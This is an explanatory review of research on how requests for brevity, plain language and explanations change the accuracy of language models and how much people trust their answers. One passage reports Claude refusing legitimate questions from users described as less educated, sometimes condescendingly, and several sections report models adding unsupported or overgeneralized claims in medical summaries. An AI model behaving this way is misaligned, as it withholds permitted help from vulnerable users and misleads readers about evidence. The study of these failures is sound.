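Llama 3.1 405B was tested in both experiments. Asking for concise answers made it significantly worse at resisting false premises in Phare, but asking for brief answers raised its accuracy from 41.5% to 67.2% on Hakim's selected problems. These opposite effects must come from differences in the tasks, the prompts or the scoring.

The tasks differ in what a short reply can leave out. Every problem in Hakim's tests has a correct answer that fits in a letter, a number or a single word. Once the model has given that answer, further text can't raise its score, but it can change the answer or make it harder to find. In Phare, the obvious short answer is often wrong, and the correct reply may be a sentence of objection that a model told to use "a few words" leaves out.

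Asking for a short answer is safest when the question is sound and needs only a brief fact, such as a capital city or a date. It is riskier when the question may rest on a mistake. Someone who asks how often to take a drug may not know that it was withdrawn, and a paragraph explaining this would be a better reply than "Twice a day." Asking for a short answer can also be risky for calculations, because the model may need to write out the working to reach even a short result.

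### Shortening the reasoning

A model without built-in reasoning works through a problem in its reply, so asking it to "answer briefly" can shorten the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers have also tried asking for concise reasoning, which keeps the steps but uses fewer words, as Wei and colleagues did in their terse worked examples.

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on five small models solving GSM8K problems. Adding "Be Concise" to the prompt preserved 99.9% of their usual accuracy on average, but replies were 88.5% of their usual length. Other prompts for concise reasoning gave inconsistent results. A mild instruction may be harmless partly because it barely shortens the replies.

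The trade-off is clearer with stronger instructions. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), researchers told models to write their steps as bullet points, without spaces, in numbers alone or in Chinese. The relationship between length and accuracy was nearly the same for every style, which the researchers had not expected. Models could shorten their usual chains considerably without losing much accuracy, but beyond that point, accuracy depended more on length than on style. The researchers propose that each problem needs a minimum number of tokens, and this idea predicted accuracy well on a set of competition math problems. If they are right, a fixed word limit will reduce accuracy on hard problems but not on easy ones.

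Reasoning models can also shorten their traces when asked. In an experiment described in *SEER* (2025), a prompt that asked for reasoning "as concisely as possible" more than halved the length of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on HumanEval, a programming test. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in several cases, including Qwen3-8B on the same test, but the effect varied between models and tasks.

Other evidence for short reasoning comes from chains that models wrote without any length instruction. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several attempts by a reasoning model at the same question. On math tests, the shortest chain was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model, and the longest was less accurate than a random one. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't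 explain the difference. But an attempt that goes wrong early may grow long as the model attempts corrections, and telling the model to stop sooner wouldn't fix the original mistake. The result therefore supports picking the shortest of several attempts, which is different from asking for a short one.

Training offers a more direct test because it changes how the model normally responds. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in two phases, one on hard problems to build reasoning ability and another to make the reasoning concise. The resulting models wrote much shorter chains of reasoning and were as accurate as before, or more accurate in some cases, so at least some of the usual length was unnecessary.

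*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compares pairs of models from the same family and size, one trained on long chains of thought and one not, and the results support both of the opening predictions. On a set of easy math problems, this training lowered Phi-4's score by 6.69 points and made it use 16 times as many tokens. The smaller Phi-4-mini gained 15 points with about 11 times as many tokens. The stronger model presumably needed the extra steps less, so they were more likely to lower its score.

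### Short replies from reasoning models

A reasoning model can in principle think at length and still give a one-line reply. In the same paper, reasoning models told to answer "in minimal tokens" and give no explanation used 38% to 63% fewer tokens and lost 1.4 to 3.9 points of accuracy. Most of a reasoning model's tokens are usually in its reasoning trace, so a cut this large suggests that the instruction shortened the reasoning as well as the reply. The loss of accuracy was small, but these were basic math problems.

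In April 2026, Anthropic added a similar instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the model had to keep its final replies to 100 words and its text between tool calls (requests to act outside the conversation, such as opening a file or running a test) to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

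Anthropic attributes the damage to the instruction combined with other changes to the prompt, so the 3% doesn't measure the effect of brevity alone. The limit on text between tool calls may have mattered more than the one on final replies. That text becomes part of the model's input for the next step, much like the steps in a chain of thought. If the model uses it to record which files it has checked and what it found, a 25-word limit can remove something it will need later. A limit on the final reply can't affect work that is already finished, though it can make the model leave out details the programmer needs.

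### Solving first, shortening afterwards

The safest way to get a short answer should be to let the model solve the problem without a length limit and then ask it to shorten the result. Like a request for a post-hoc explanation, the request to shorten then comes too late to affect the steps or the answer. None of the experiments above tests this procedure directly, so its advantage is inferred from the order in which a model writes.

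Putting both requests in one message, as in "solve this in full, then give the answer in one sentence", is more convenient but protects accuracy less, because the words "one sentence" are in the prompt while the model is working and could shorten the steps. Sending two separate messages avoids this but makes the exchange longer. With the orange-drink problem, the first reply would contain the calculation and the second would be "15 liters".

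A shortened answer can leave out needed content. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compares default and brief replies from ten models with reference answers. When the prompt asked for brevity, ROUGE-L precision, which measures how much of a reply's wording matches the reference, rose for seven of the ten models. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 21.3 to 41.5. Scores that appear to measure recall, or how much of the reference the reply contained, fell for six of the ten, including a drop from 57.0 to 46.0 for Gemma-2-9B. The brief replies had less surplus text, but often less of the needed content too. These scores compare wording, so they are only a rough guide to coverage, and a reply can match the reference closely and still be wrong.

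A user who asks a model to shorten a reply can specify what the short version must include, as in "two sentences, but keep any warnings and tell me if my question was based on a mistake". The user can also compare the short version with the full reply to check whether it changed the answer or dropped a condition.

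## What a request for plain language does to accuracy

Unlike a strict word limit, a plain-language request leaves a model room to work through a problem or point out a mistake in the question. But rewording can make a sentence false, because a condition that makes it hard to read may also be needed to make it true. Most of the evidence comes from medical and scientific texts, which researchers can check against a source or show to an expert. This evidence doesn't show much about whether a model makes more arithmetic mistakes when it writes for a child.

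### Whether models write at the requested level

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. The models based their answers on reports by experts and wrote all five versions in response to a single prompt. Panigrahi and August measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. Ideally, this share would rise from each level to the next.

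Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on did best, but managed this for only 46% of the questions. All the models did better when the five readers ranged from a child to an expert.

| Model | Jargon rose at every step, college student to senior researcher | Jargon rose at every step, child to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
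| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% |

This is a strict test, because one wrong step out of four counts as a failure. Random ordering would put five texts in the correct order only once in 120 tries, so even 5% is better than chance. Most of the failures were at the upper levels. Jargon rose between the college student and the junior PhD student for 88% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. But GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher only 28% of the time, and those two readers hardly need different wording. Models therefore seem able to make a text easier, but not to make fine adjustments to its difficulty.

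The easier versions also tended to contain less information. For 72% to 82% of the questions, the college student's version had fewer separate facts than the version one level up. Panigrahi and August count this as a success because 13 of the 16 people in their preliminary study wanted less information as they lowered the level, but a reader who needs all the facts would miss some.

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which education level an explanation was written for. GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Three people then judged the level of each explanation without knowing who it was for. The majority chose the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They thought most of the explanations were for high-school readers.

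For comparison, the researchers collected explanations from websites for 40 questions, and people matched 79% of those to the right level. This comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4 because the graduate-level texts came from journals and research papers and the elementary ones from a forum for simple explanations, so their style could have revealed the level. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023.

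### What readability formulas measure

Researchers usually check whether a model has simplified a text with a readability formula. The most common one in research on plain-language summaries is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a score of 7 means that a seventh-grader should be able to read the text. "The drug lowers blood pressure" has five words and seven syllables, which gives 1.95 + 16.52 − 15.59, or about 2.9. "The drug raises blood pressure" has the same counts and the same score, although the two sentences contradict each other. The same words in a meaningless order, "Pressure the blood lowers drug", also score 2.9.

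A dangerous omission can even improve a text's score on the formula. "Take this drug daily unless you have kidney disease" scores at grade 5.0. Without the last five words, it scores 0.7. A model can reach a low grade by explaining the warning in short sentences or by deleting it, and the score doesn't show which it did.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation between Flesch-Kincaid and the ratings was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With so few summaries, the true figure could plausibly be from −0.1 to 0.4, but even 0.4 would be weak. One summary mentioned "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained that it was a very serious lung disease. Readers gave this summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the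 formulas put it at college level or above. The ratings reflect how easy the text felt, and a comprehension test might give different results.

The formulas can also give different grades to the same text. In a study of leaflets about breast surgery, described below, the same simplified texts had a median grade of 5.8 on Flesch-Kincaid and 11.1 on the Coleman–Liau index. So whether a model has met a "sixth-grade" target can depend on which formula the researcher chose.

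### Simplified medical leaflets

Simplifying a text can reduce its accuracy by introducing false statements, or its coverage by leaving out information the reader needs. A fact-checker would find no errors in a leaflet that describes an eye disease correctly but doesn't mention follow-up visits.

Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*. They had ChatGPT, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft Copilot write about each of ten uncommon retinal diseases twice, once with no reading level specified and once at a seventh-grade level. Both prompts set the same two-paragraph limit. Three retina surgeons rated the 60 texts from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. The table shows the average ratings for the standard texts, then for the simplified ones.

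| Model | Reading grade | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.1 → 10.3 | 4.70 → 4.60 | 4.15 → 4.10 |
| Gemini | 14.8 → 7.9 | 4.85 → 4.55 | 4.15 → 4.00 |
| Copilot | 14.6 → 10.8 | 4.30 → 4.10 | 3.95 → 3.80 |

None of the drops in accuracy or completeness was statistically significant. (Elsewhere the paper gives Copilot's simplified texts 4.20 for accuracy.) But all three models missed the seventh-grade target, and only Gemini came close when averaged over four formulas. The results for ChatGPT and Copilot therefore show the effect of simplifying a college-level text to a high-school level. Gemini simplified the most and had the largest drop in accuracy, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

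The surgeons reported long-term surveillance, the regular checks a patient needs for years afterwards, most often as missing from the simplified texts. They had also found gaps on this topic in the standard texts, so simplification can't be the only cause. They complained much less about jargon in the simplified texts than in the standard ones. When asked which simplified text they would give to patients, they chose ChatGPT's 82% of the time and Gemini's 13%, even though Gemini's was the easiest to read.

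In *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for guides to breast cancer surgery and reconstruction. They covered six topics and ran each prompt five times, with and without the instruction "Write the guide like I am in sixth grade," which produced 30 standard guides and 30 simplified ones. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 10.0 for the standard guides and 5.8 for the simplified ones, which is about the requested level.

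Two reviewers scored the guides with DISCERN, a questionnaire that rates the quality of health information from 16 to 80. The median was 56.2 for the standard guides and 53.5 for the simplified ones, both in the "good" range. Sriram and colleagues found no significant difference (p = .083), but their test also included 99 ordinary web pages and wasn't designed to isolate the effect of simplification. The simplified guides had the lower median on all six topics, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64 if simplification made no difference. DISCERN rates a guide as a whole, so a guide could score well and still contain a factual error.

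### What a null result from a small panel can show

Both papers conclude that simplification preserved quality. Their results make a large loss unlikely, at least for these chatbots, which date from January 2025 or earlier, but don't rule out a smaller one.

In the retinal study, three surgeons rated each model's texts on ten diseases, giving 30 ratings per model at each reading level. Because the researchers ran 12 tests, they counted a result as significant only if p was below .004. If the 30 ratings were independent, a drop would have needed to be roughly half a point on the five-point scale to pass that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because each text received three of the ratings, so they weren't fully independent. The largest drop in the table is 0.30, and even a real drop of that size would probably not be statistically significant in a study of this size.

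Rare errors are even harder to detect. If experts find no dangerous mistake in 30 simplified leaflets, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show that simplifying is harmless, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy would matter, then examine enough texts to rule out a loss that large.

In a later study, *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 200 answers about diabetes from ten models, including ChatGPT 5.2-Thinking, in January 2026. Answers that were harder to read tended to get lower quality scores, which raises the possibility that easy wording and good content go together. However, the researchers never asked for simpler versions. Some models may write better than others in every respect, and the result doesn't show what happens to a good answer when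 the same model has to simplify it.

### False additions and missing details

Older studies checked simplified texts more closely. For *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each summarize 115 abstracts of randomized medical trials in plain language. Two senior medical students rated how accurately each of the 345 summaries described the patients, the treatment, what it was compared with, the outcomes and the results, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). They also checked anything the models had added.

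| Model | Average rating | Reduction in reading grade | Summaries with a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | −0.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 2.9 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 38.3% |

Alpaca was the most accurate, but it mostly copied from the abstract and deleted parts of it, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals. Joseph and colleagues see a trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. The table is consistent with that trade-off, but it compares three different models, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between the models. A cleaner test would have one model write both a technical and a plain summary of each abstract.

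Explaining something in plain language requires some additions, and many were correct, but others were not. GPT-4 correctly added that whiplash is an injury from the head jerking hard. Another abstract described a study of whether the drug raloxifene protected the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 presented this question as a finding and didn't mention that the study was in rats, writing that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones."

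An omission can make a result impossible to understand. Another trial compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personalized advice, one of which included a genetic test. In its summary, GPT-4 wrote only about people who learned whether they had a risk gene, and reported that knowing this made no difference to what they ate. It left out the group that received general advice, so a reader couldn't tell what the researchers had compared.

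In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ran a larger automatic check. They gave 14 models 1,000 passages to simplify, broke the results into single claims, and counted those the original passage didn't support. The rate of unsupported claims was 5% for GPT-4, 6% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for Llama-3 70B, but 31% for Alpaca and 47% for one small model. When the researchers examined 100 unsupported claims from the better models, about half were insertions and about half were substitutions. Most were severe, meaning they introduced a new idea or substantially changed the main one.

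The program that checked the claims agreed with human judgement on 92 of 100 examples. That 8% disagreement is larger than the 5% error rate it found for GPT-4, so the small differences among the best models mean little. The benchmark also counts a true explanation as unsupported if it isn't in the original, which penalizes models for adding explanations that lay readers need. It doesn't measure coverage either, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could score perfectly by repeating one true sentence and dropping the rest.

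All of these models are now well out of date, so the rates don't describe current models. The difference between the two methods still matters, because Joseph and colleagues checked whether each important part of a trial was present, which reveals omissions, while Ravichander and colleagues checked only what the models had written.

### Explaining details instead of removing them

People also leave things out when they write simply. In *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024), about 200 people read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of difficulty. The simplest summaries contained less information than the most complex ones, whether experts or a model wrote them. Readers new to a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. Readers who already knew the topic got no such benefit and were more likely to skip parts of the simplest version,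 most often the section on the study's limitations.

In a further experiment, August and colleagues tried to have the model explain difficult details instead of removing them. The summaries became longer but still helped readers with little knowledge of the subject. This suggests that a user who needs to keep every detail should ask the model to explain hard terms, without also asking for a short reply.

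### How one trial becomes a general claim

A simplified sentence can overgeneralize without obviously adding anything. In the earlier example, "the drug lowered blood pressure in most adults in the trial" became "the drug lowers blood pressure". The second version drops the quantity and the group, and it moves to the present tense, which turns a result from one group of people into a general fact. A further change turns that fact into advice, such as "people with high blood pressure should take the drug". Each change makes the sentence easier to read or more useful to a lay reader, but also takes it further beyond what the trial showed.

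Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They asked for summaries without specifying a lay audience or easy wording, so their results show what models do when nobody requests plain language. One example is a claim in LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug.

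| | Original conclusion | LLaMA's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | "was superior to placebo" | "is an effective and safe treatment option" |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not given |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not given |
| Patients | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Not mentioned |

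The original conclusion is a comparison of the drug with a placebo, not a claim that the drug is safe. Someone who read only LLaMA's version might infer that the drug is suitable for any young person with the disease, at any dose and for any length of time.

The most common change was to introduce a generic, a statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "children like sweets". When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts, it introduced a generic in 25.5% of cases, changed the past tense to the present in 20.5%, and turned a description into a recommendation in 2.5%. It also replaced a generic with a narrower statement in 8.5%.

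Newer models mostly did worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these broad kinds. When asked simply for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B included such a conclusion in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may favor confident, widely applicable answers, but they didn't test this.

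The models also did worse than professional writers. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts were writing for doctors, though, and a university press office might have done worse than they did.

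### Asking the model to be careful

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. They estimated each prompt's effect as a coefficient, B, which means the prompt multiplies the odds of a broad conclusion by e^B.

The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect (B = −0.148, p = .587). The estimate means that the odds fell by about 14%, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include anything from halving them to raising them by almost half. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds (B = 0.640, p = .020). These are the shares of medical summaries with a broad conclusion for four of the models:

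| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The step-by-step prompt had no overall effect because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. This overall result fits the earlier finding that writing out steps helps mainly with calculation and logic, since keeping a qualifier such as "in most adults" in a sentence requires neither.

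It is unclear why the accuracy prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that it worked like telling people not to think of a pink elephant. They tested only one wording, so more specific instructions, such as "keep the past tense, the dose and the number of patients", might still help. They recommend that developers build in a past-tense rule, but they didn't test one.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. This is useful to developers, but many chat apps don't let users change the setting.

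### When a broader claim is justified

Someone who asks for plain language usually wants to know what a finding means for them, and a strict report of what happened to 300 patients in 2019 doesn't tell them. Science would be of little use if nobody generalized from a sample. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, but they counted every departure from the original text without judging whether the evidence supported the broader claims.

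As a result, their count includes changes of very different importance. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Few readers would make a worse decision because of that change in tense. Omitting the dose and duration from the dulaglutide claim could matter much more. The overgeneralization rates therefore don't measure how often harmful errors occur.

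Peters and Chin-Yee reply that a user who asks only for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings. This answer works well for summaries, but less well for requests to explain a study to a lay reader, which call for some adaptation. Even then, the model should have evidence for any broader claim it makes. Agreement among many trials may provide that evidence, but a single abstract rarely does. A plain sentence can also keep the study's limits: "In one six-month study, this drug worked better than a dummy pill for young people with type 2 diabetes."

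The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The test is easy to repeat on a newer model because it needs only the original abstracts and a way to classify the conclusions.

### When the user seems less educated

People often ask for simplicity by describing themselves, as in "I left school at 14, so keep it simple." This gives the model both information about the user and an instruction about the text, and the two can have separate effects.

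Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, varying only a short biography of the user placed before the questions. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On 1,000 science exam questions, Claude also did significantly worse for less educated users, but GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who had both traits.

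Refusals account for part of Claude's loss of accuracy. It declined to answer less educated, non-native English speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. Some of its refusals were condescending or imitated broken English. In others, it said the question seemed too far from the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

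These models are from 2023 and 2024. Language models had written many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues say caricature in them may have exaggerated the effect. The questions were multiple choice and none of the prompts asked for simpler wording, so the experiment doesn't show that "explain it simply" makes answers less accurate.

In the medical studies, the prompt "Write the guide like I am in sixth grade" both sets a reading level and describes the user as a child, so either could be responsible if quality fell slightly in those guides. A prompt such as "Use short sentences and everyday words, and explain any medical terms" asks for similar wording without describing the reader.

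## Whether explanations make wrong answers more convincing

A wrong answer does little harm if the reader spots the mistake, so the effect of an explanation depends partly on how it affects the reader's judgement. Researchers measure this by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept.

### Two measures of misplaced trust

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that readers accept. Some researchers also report false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a reader accepts 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and false trust is 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

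An explanation can change false trust without changing the false acceptance rate. If it persuades the reader to accept 48 of the right answers and the same 30 wrong ones, false trust falls to 38%. False trust also falls when the model improves, even if the reader gets no better at spotting mistakes. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the reader still accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, false trust is about 4%.

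The false acceptance rate avoids both problems, but a reader who rejects every answer gets a perfect score of zero. Researchers therefore also need to report the share of right answers that readers accept. The gap between the two rates, 20 points in this example, measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested five ways of presenting an answer to people who couldn't easily check it. They used physics, chemistry and math problems from the JEE-Advanced, a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems at that level. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four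 wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations from a different model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups got arguments that the answer was right, and the other got arguments for and against it.

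| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

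People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, so the problems were about as hard to check as the researchers intended.

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness." With the one-sided argument, acceptance did rise for both right answers (by 13.6 points) and wrong ones (by 3.8). But contrary to the abstract, people who read the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones. They also told the two apart as well as people who read arguments for and against.

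The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half of the answers are wrong, the false acceptance rate equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. This gives about 53% for the answer alone and 55% for the trace, instead of 54.2% and 54.0%. The two sets of figures seem to include slightly different numbers of responses. Traces raise acceptance of wrong answers by about two points in the calculated figures and lower it by 0.2 points in the others, and neither change is meaningful.

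False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The trace group's false trust was lower mainly because its members accepted more right answers, so the difference doesn't mean that explanations protected people from wrong ones.

### How much the experiment can show

The results are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If the judgements were independent, the true effect of a trace on acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a fall to a rise of about 14 points. The 3.8-point rise with the one-sided argument is similarly uncertain. Because each person judged several answers, the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

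Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the group that read arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument (p = .017). The odds of judging an answer correctly were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = .032). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis. For wrong answers, neither the trace nor the answer alone differed significantly from the arguments for and against. They didn't test the trace against the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to show that traces persuade people of wrong answers.

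The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a one-sided argument is more dangerous than a balanced one. It doesn't show that a reasoning trace makes wrong answers more convincing than they would be with no explanation.

### Arguments for and against

Asking a model to argue both sides is an attractive remedy because a user can do it in any chat window. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, where an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to accept it. People who read both arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, so the arguments seem to have done more than make them suspicious of every answer.

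But the arguments against an answer can be weak. In the study, DeepSeek R1 solved one integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying an actual mistake. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether such a warning applies.

The value of reading arguments for and against an answer also depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong on most questions. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 95% of the time, people would correctly judge about 74 out of 100 answers with the trace, 67 with arguments for and against, and 60 with the answer alone. Compared with the trace, arguments for and against would lead people to reject about 20 more right answers for each additional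 wrong answer they avoided.

That tradeoff could be worthwhile for someone checking a drug dose but not for someone settling a bet. The calculation is only an illustration, because people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew was right 95% of the time.

### What readers think they have learned

After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after a different model had produced the answers, so the arguments could not describe how that model reached them. The traces did come from the model that gave the answers, although the earlier faithfulness experiments showed that a trace can be an incomplete account.

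People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, but only 36% of the others. They judged those other answers more accurately (67% against 56%), partly because most of them were wrong. A confused or meandering trace may therefore have served as a warning. This could explain why people who couldn't solve the problems still benefited from reading the traces, although the experiment didn't test it. A summary, which is what major AI companies usually show users, might remove that warning. People who read summaries did have a smaller gap between right and wrong answers than those who read traces.

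### Factual questions with explanations and sources

A larger experiment found clearer evidence that explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults answer eight two-choice factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers wrote Theta's replies in advance using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of the replies were wrong. Each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

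The questions came from facts in two children's books of surprising trivia. The researchers kept only 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. This table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's reply | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
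| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 8.8 percentage points when Theta was right and 6.7 when it was wrong. About one more person in 15 therefore accepted a wrong answer when it came with an explanation. The increase for wrong answers is based on more than 1,200 responses, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

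Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they wanted to ask, compared with only 28% when it included one. With an explanation, participants' confidence in their final answer also rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake, so the agreement figures could underestimate the harm.

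ChatGPT had written the wrong explanations when prompted to explain why the wrong answer was correct. Like the one-sided arguments about exam problems, these explanations defended an answer that someone else had chosen. Kim and colleagues say the explanations were similar in kind to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

They also cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition. It also found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers and that inconsistencies could reduce this effect.

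### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources were more useful than explanations. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. When it was right, adding them raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so fake or irrelevant links might not have helped.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked still got only 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so.

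Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another reply said skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

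People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions seem to have put some people off, but Kim and colleagues didn't plant them, and only three questions had them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

### When people could choose their own prompts

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

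The participants then repeated the same questions with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, including "Explain step by step" and "Explain like I'm five". They could also ask for sources or challenge the answer. They submitted the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt more confident because they had seen more information or because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

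The study shows that people can become more confident after further prompting without reaching a different answer. If the first answer was wrong, that extra confidence was misplaced. The study doesn't show what either kind of explanation did on its own, because it was small and people could use any of the suggested prompts.

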